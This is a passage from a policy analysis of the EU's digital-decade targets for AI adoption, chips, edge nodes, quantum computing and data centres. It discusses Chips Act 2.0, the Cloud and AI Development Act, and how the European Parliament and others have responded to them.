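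Still, firms in 27 countries can answer a simple yes-or-no question in the same way, and a first trial usually has to come before deeper use. Questions about productivity gains would produce vaguer answers, because few small firms could say how much software contributed to a good year. But the yes-or-no measure was more informative when AI was rare and firms had to make an effort to use it, and it will become less informative as AI becomes a standard part of office software.

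The law's wording suits firms that have no good use for AI better than the Commission's separate test for AI does. The phrase "in line with their business operations" allows a firm to decide against AI, and "one or more" allows it to choose a more suitable technology. A 75 percent target for AI alone would count that decision as a failure, even when it was sensible.

If the EU wants a target for AI, the Commission should propose one openly in the coming review, so that Parliament and the Council can debate the number. Counting firms that use AI in their main line of work would be more useful than continuing to count those that have tried it once.

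## What do the chip and computing targets require, and can they be met?

The law sets one target each for chips, edge computing and quantum computing. The EU will almost certainly miss the chip target. It is on course to pass the edge target two years early, and it has officially met the quantum one. None of the three covers the large data centres and specialised processors that the biggest AI models need. The Commission reports a growing shortage of these.

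The latest results and forecasts come from the annex to the European Commission's 2026 report:

| Target in the law | What the indicator counts | Latest result | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 20 percent of world production of cutting-edge chips by value, made in the Union, by 2030 | Share of world revenue across the whole chip industry | 8.8 percent | Roughly unchanged |
| At least 10,000 climate-neutral, highly secure edge nodes, placed so that businesses everywhere get a response within a few milliseconds, by 2030 | Estimated number of nodes | 7,451 | About 14,000 |
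| A first computer with quantum acceleration by 2025 | Number of quantum computers | 6 | 10 |

### Twenty percent of what?

Chips, or semiconductors, process and store data in every computer. AI depends on the most advanced ones, because training a large model takes an enormous number of calculations. The industry labels chip generations in nanometres, with lower numbers for newer ones. The EU relies almost entirely on the United States and Asia for chips below 5 nanometres, including AI chips, according to the European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), a proposal for a second EU chips law.

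The target in Article 4 is for producing cutting-edge semiconductors "in the Union", though the law never defines "cutting-edge". The indicator is much broader and uses revenue data from International Data Corporation (IDC), a market research firm. According to a footnote in the Chips Act 2.0 proposal, IDC's data cover design software, factory equipment and materials as well as chips of every generation. The data include only companies headquartered in the EU.

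If the indicator follows that method, as it appears to, the EU's score would include simple car-window chips made by a German company in Malaysia, but not the world's best AI chips if a Taiwanese-owned factory made them in Germany.

The Commission's broad measure has some support in the law's preamble, where the European Parliament and Council call for a stronger chip industry from materials and design through to packaging. But the target in the article itself is for cutting-edge production. The broad measure also makes the EU's position look stronger, because the EU is strong in equipment, materials and specialised chips for cars and factories. Its share of cutting-edge production alone is probably far below 8.8 percent.

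EU-based production equals about one fifth of the chips that the EU consumes, according to the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026). The 20 percent target is for the EU's share of world production, so this figure doesn't mean that the EU has met it.

### Why the share barely moves

EU companies' chip revenue grew from €53 billion in 2019 to an estimated €93 billion in 2025. But their share of the world total rose only from 8.6 percent in 2021 to 8.8 percent in 2025, according to the main text of the European Commission's 2026 report. At that pace, the EU would need more than two centuries to reach 20 percent.

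The forecast puts EU revenue at €143 billion in 2030, about 9 percent of a world market of more than €1.6 trillion. A 20 percent share would require about €320 billion. To reach that, EU companies would have to increase their revenue by about 28 percent a year from 2025, whereas the forecast implies annual growth of only 9 percent.

AI explains much of the problem. Over the past two years, processors and memory for AI data centres have driven the market's growth, while sales of most other chips have stagnated. The Commission expects AI-related components to make up more than 70 percent of the market by 2030. European companies hardly make these products, so they can do well in car and industrial chips and still gain no market share.

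### What the first Chips Act has brought

The EU's first Chips Act has been in force since September 2023. It funds shared research facilities, creates a system for monitoring shortages, and aims to attract "first-of-a-kind" factories, meaning plants of a type the EU does not yet have. By June 2026, companies had announced 13 such projects worth more than €32 billion. For the same part of the law, the Chips Act 2.0 proposal reports over €52 billion in public and private money committed to production facilities. The two totals probably cover different sets of projects, but the Commission does not explain the difference.

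The Act has also financed pilot lines, small production lines where companies can test a new technology before building a full factory. They have received €3.7 billion, and one is for chips more advanced than the 2-nanometre generation. Alongside the Act, 14 countries and 47 companies are carrying out a joint microelectronics programme worth about €20 billion, although 11 of its 68 planned projects have been dropped.

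These investments have not yet made the EU much less dependent. Because major projects have been lost or delayed, the European Commission concludes in its own evaluation of the Act that "sovereignty has not yet materially improved". New factories take years to build, and the EU is better at inventing chip technology than at producing it in volume. Young companies also struggle to raise private money to grow, and some move abroad or sell themselves to foreign buyers.

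A successful factory may not raise the EU's score if its owner is foreign, even though attracting new factories is one of the Act's main purposes.

### What Chips Act 2.0 would change

On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed a new law to replace the original Chips Act. The original Act concentrated on supply, and the proposal adds measures to create demand. For example, a public authority buying equipment for critical infrastructure could consider security of supply as well as price, and public bodies could become the first customers for new European chips. The proposal would also speed up permits and let the Commission ask companies for information before a shortage becomes a crisis.

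Its most ambitious element is a factory for AI chips and other advanced semiconductors. This would be the first plant in the EU to combine leading-edge manufacturing with advanced packaging, which joins several small chips into one component. Pilot production could start between 2030 and 2033.

The Commission says the proposal should help the EU meet its 2030 chip target, but this is implausible because a plant that begins test production in 2030 at the earliest cannot add much to that year's sales. Parliament and the Council must also agree on the text first. Two weeks after the proposal, the Commission published a forecast that the EU's share would stay flat.

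### Keep, lower or replace the 20 percent goal?

A government cannot plan sensibly around a target that requires growth of 28 percent a year. National roadmaps already contain €50.2 billion for semiconductors, 17 percent of their total budget, and the forecast remains flat. An unrealistic target can still be useful because it gives ministers an argument for spending on chips, and lowering it now could discourage companies deciding where to build. There is also political support for ambition, as ministers from all 27 countries called for a stronger Chips Act in September 2025.

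A lower target, such as 12 percent, would be more realistic. But if the indicator stayed the same, the EU could meet that target by selling more factory equipment to Asia, without making any additional advanced chips.

Replacing the target is the better option. The Commission itself describes the EU's role in the industry as based more on equipment, research and specialised chips than on mass production of the most advanced ones. A new target could cover advanced manufacturing capacity in the EU, whoever owns it. Another could track the share of the chips used in the EU that comes from EU factories, especially in sectors such as cars, energy and defence. That measure would also be flawed, because it would rise if European industry shrank and bought fewer foreign chips. Still, it would show how exposed the EU is to a supplier stopping deliveries, which is the danger both chips laws are meant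 to reduce.

### Edge nodes: ahead of schedule, but mostly small and private

Edge nodes are useful for running AI models when speed matters. For example, a factory with an edge node on site can use AI to check camera images of parts on a production line and reject faulty ones without waiting for a distant data centre. Training the model still requires large data centres.

The EU had an estimated 7,451 qualifying nodes at the end of 2025, and the Commission expects it to pass 10,000 in 2028. The estimate is rough. Researchers interviewed just over 430 IT managers by telephone, an average of about 16 per country, and used an online directory to count public nodes. For nodes on companies' own premises, they combined EU business statistics with ratios from Germany's statistical office, because no EU-wide ratios existed. The method changed so much in 2025 that the result cannot be compared with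 earlier years, so the forecast is not based on a solid trend.

The number of nodes is also a poor measure of computing power, because the indicator counts each node as one, whatever its capacity. About 89 percent of the nodes are on companies' own premises and each typically fill half a server rack. Data centres make up only 6 percent of the nodes but could provide up to 92 percent of the capacity.

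The count also doesn't show whether the nodes are where the law calls for them. Germany, France and the Netherlands have 51 percent of the public nodes, and rural areas are among the lowest priorities for new ones. A small rural manufacturer gains nothing from a private node in a car factory 200 kilometres away. The EU could pass 10,000 nodes and still leave many businesses without the fast response the target is meant to provide.

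If nodes did not have to be climate-neutral and secure, the EU would already have passed its target, because more than 17,000 on companies' premises alone would count towards it.

### The quantum milestone

Quantum computers use the behaviour of very small particles to perform some calculations in ways that ordinary computers cannot. They may eventually help with certain machine-learning problems, but today's large AI models do not depend on them.

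The Commission considers the target met since 2024, when France and Germany received the first two quantum simulators, machines built to imitate physical systems. The indicator now stands at 6, but it seems to reflect purchases more than working machines. By the end of 2025, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together, had bought six quantum computers, but only two were inaugurated that year.

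The law requires a computer "with quantum acceleration", and it is debatable whether the EU has one. The Commission acknowledges that today's quantum computers all make too many errors to show a clear advantage over conventional ones. A machine that corrects its own errors would cost hundreds of millions of euros. Europe hosts around 40 percent of the world's quantum computers, but its companies attracted only 23 percent of investment in the technology in 2025, compared with 64 percent for American companies. The milestone is a reasonable first step, but it doesn't show that the EU will reach the provision's aim of being at the cutting edge by 2030.

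### The missing target for data centres

When the law passed in 2022, none of its targets covered large data centres or the AI processors inside them. This now looks like a serious gap. The EU had about 12 gigawatts of commercial data centre capacity in 2025, or 20 percent of the world total, while the United States, with an economy of comparable size, had 42 percent. Demand for new capacity in Europe exceeded new supply for the third year in a row, and the average asking price for a small lease has risen by 51 percent since 2022.

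Capacity is also unevenly spread. Ireland has so much for its population that the Commission leaves it out of the EU average, while Hungary has the least. A signal's round trip between Poland and Frankfurt takes about 10 to 15 milliseconds, but usually less than 5 between Frankfurt and Amsterdam. This puts a Warsaw financial company that needs very fast responses at a disadvantage.

The Commission has asked governments to help it develop a new target for edge, cloud and AI data centres as part of the coming review. The choice of unit will matter because gigawatts measure electricity, and a building full of ordinary web servers can use as much as one full of AI processors. Gigawatts also don't show who controls the building. The 12-gigawatt estimate excludes data centres that companies run for themselves, and countries define and measure capacity in different ways. A target for AI would have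 to count the processors that European users can obtain, or it would repeat the problem with edge nodes.

### AI Gigafactories and the Cloud and AI Development Act

The EU is trying to close the gap with public computing for AI developers and with easier conditions for private data centres.

EuroHPC is setting up 19 AI Factories, centres that give researchers and companies access to supercomputers and expert help, along with 13 partner sites called Antennas. Together they cost about €2.6 billion and will include 15 new supercomputers. AI Gigafactories would be much larger, with enough power to train and run the most complex models. EuroHPC and participating countries plan to choose them through a joint call and share the cost with private investors. The Gigafactories could give European developers an alternative to renting from American cloud companies, but they will probably need foreign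 processors at first. Buying those chips in large numbers would push the EU further from its chip target by adding to foreign chipmakers' sales.

The Cloud and AI Development Act, proposed together with Chips Act 2.0, addresses the wider market. According to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* summary, it would simplify the rules for building data centres and make them more consistent across the EU. The Commission wants to triple data centre capacity in five to seven years. This would mean growing from about 12 to 36 gigawatts, or roughly 17 to 25 percent a year. The Act would also let governments create zones with coordinated planning and faster permits for data centres.

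Faster permits would remove one obstacle, since procedures are often long and differ from country to country. But they would not produce more electricity, and developers also face high energy prices and congested grids. Parliament's research service (EPRS) pointed out in an earlier briefing, *Cloud and AI development act* (2025), that AI would benefit from research into using computing resources more efficiently and spreading them out, as well as from building more.

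The Act's other aim is to reduce dependence on foreign providers. It would create four assurance levels for the sovereignty of cloud services and have public bodies assess the risks before they buy. Otherwise, the EU could triple its capacity and remain just as dependent if American companies owned most of the new data centres.

### Objections to the Act and Parliament's position

The European data centre association, EUDCA (2026), welcomed the proposal as an important step towards meeting the need for computing. But Peters (2026), writing for the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology lobby group, objected in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* that the Act would discriminate and split the market. According to EPRS's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), most of those who share this concern come from outside the EU.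 They have an obvious commercial interest, but customers could suffer too if the rules excluded a better or cheaper service.

Others object that the sovereignty rules are too weak. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report for Open Future by Irion and Zuzanna Warso (2026), concluded that the rules would probably preserve the status quo. It mainly objects that the Act treats dependence on foreign providers as an information security risk, because a service can be secure against hackers and still leave a government with no realistic alternative supplier.

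A third criticism concerns the capacity goal itself. A commentary in Euronews' *EU's Cloud and AI Development Act gets mixed reception* (2026) argued that tripling the market so quickly would be impossible without "intrusive market engineering". Governments could push companies to build data centres that nobody uses, but rising prices and three years of excess demand suggest this is not the immediate danger.

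ITRE has already commissioned a study that confirmed Europe's heavy dependence on foreign software and cloud providers. Sarah Knafo, the rapporteur for its 2025 report on technological sovereignty, called for sensitive data to move to servers in Europe, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs’ proposals to boost European technological sovereignty and digital infrastructure*.

In November 2026, Parliament presented a report on the Cloud and AI Development Act aimed at reducing dependence on foreign cloud and AI, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026). Members want the Act to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its technology companies grow, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026). The committee does not appear to have voted on the Act by mid-November. Its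 news page from that time, the European Parliament's *Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (2026), lists votes held on the European Competitiveness Fund and research funding and one planned on the Space Act, but none on the Cloud and AI Development Act.
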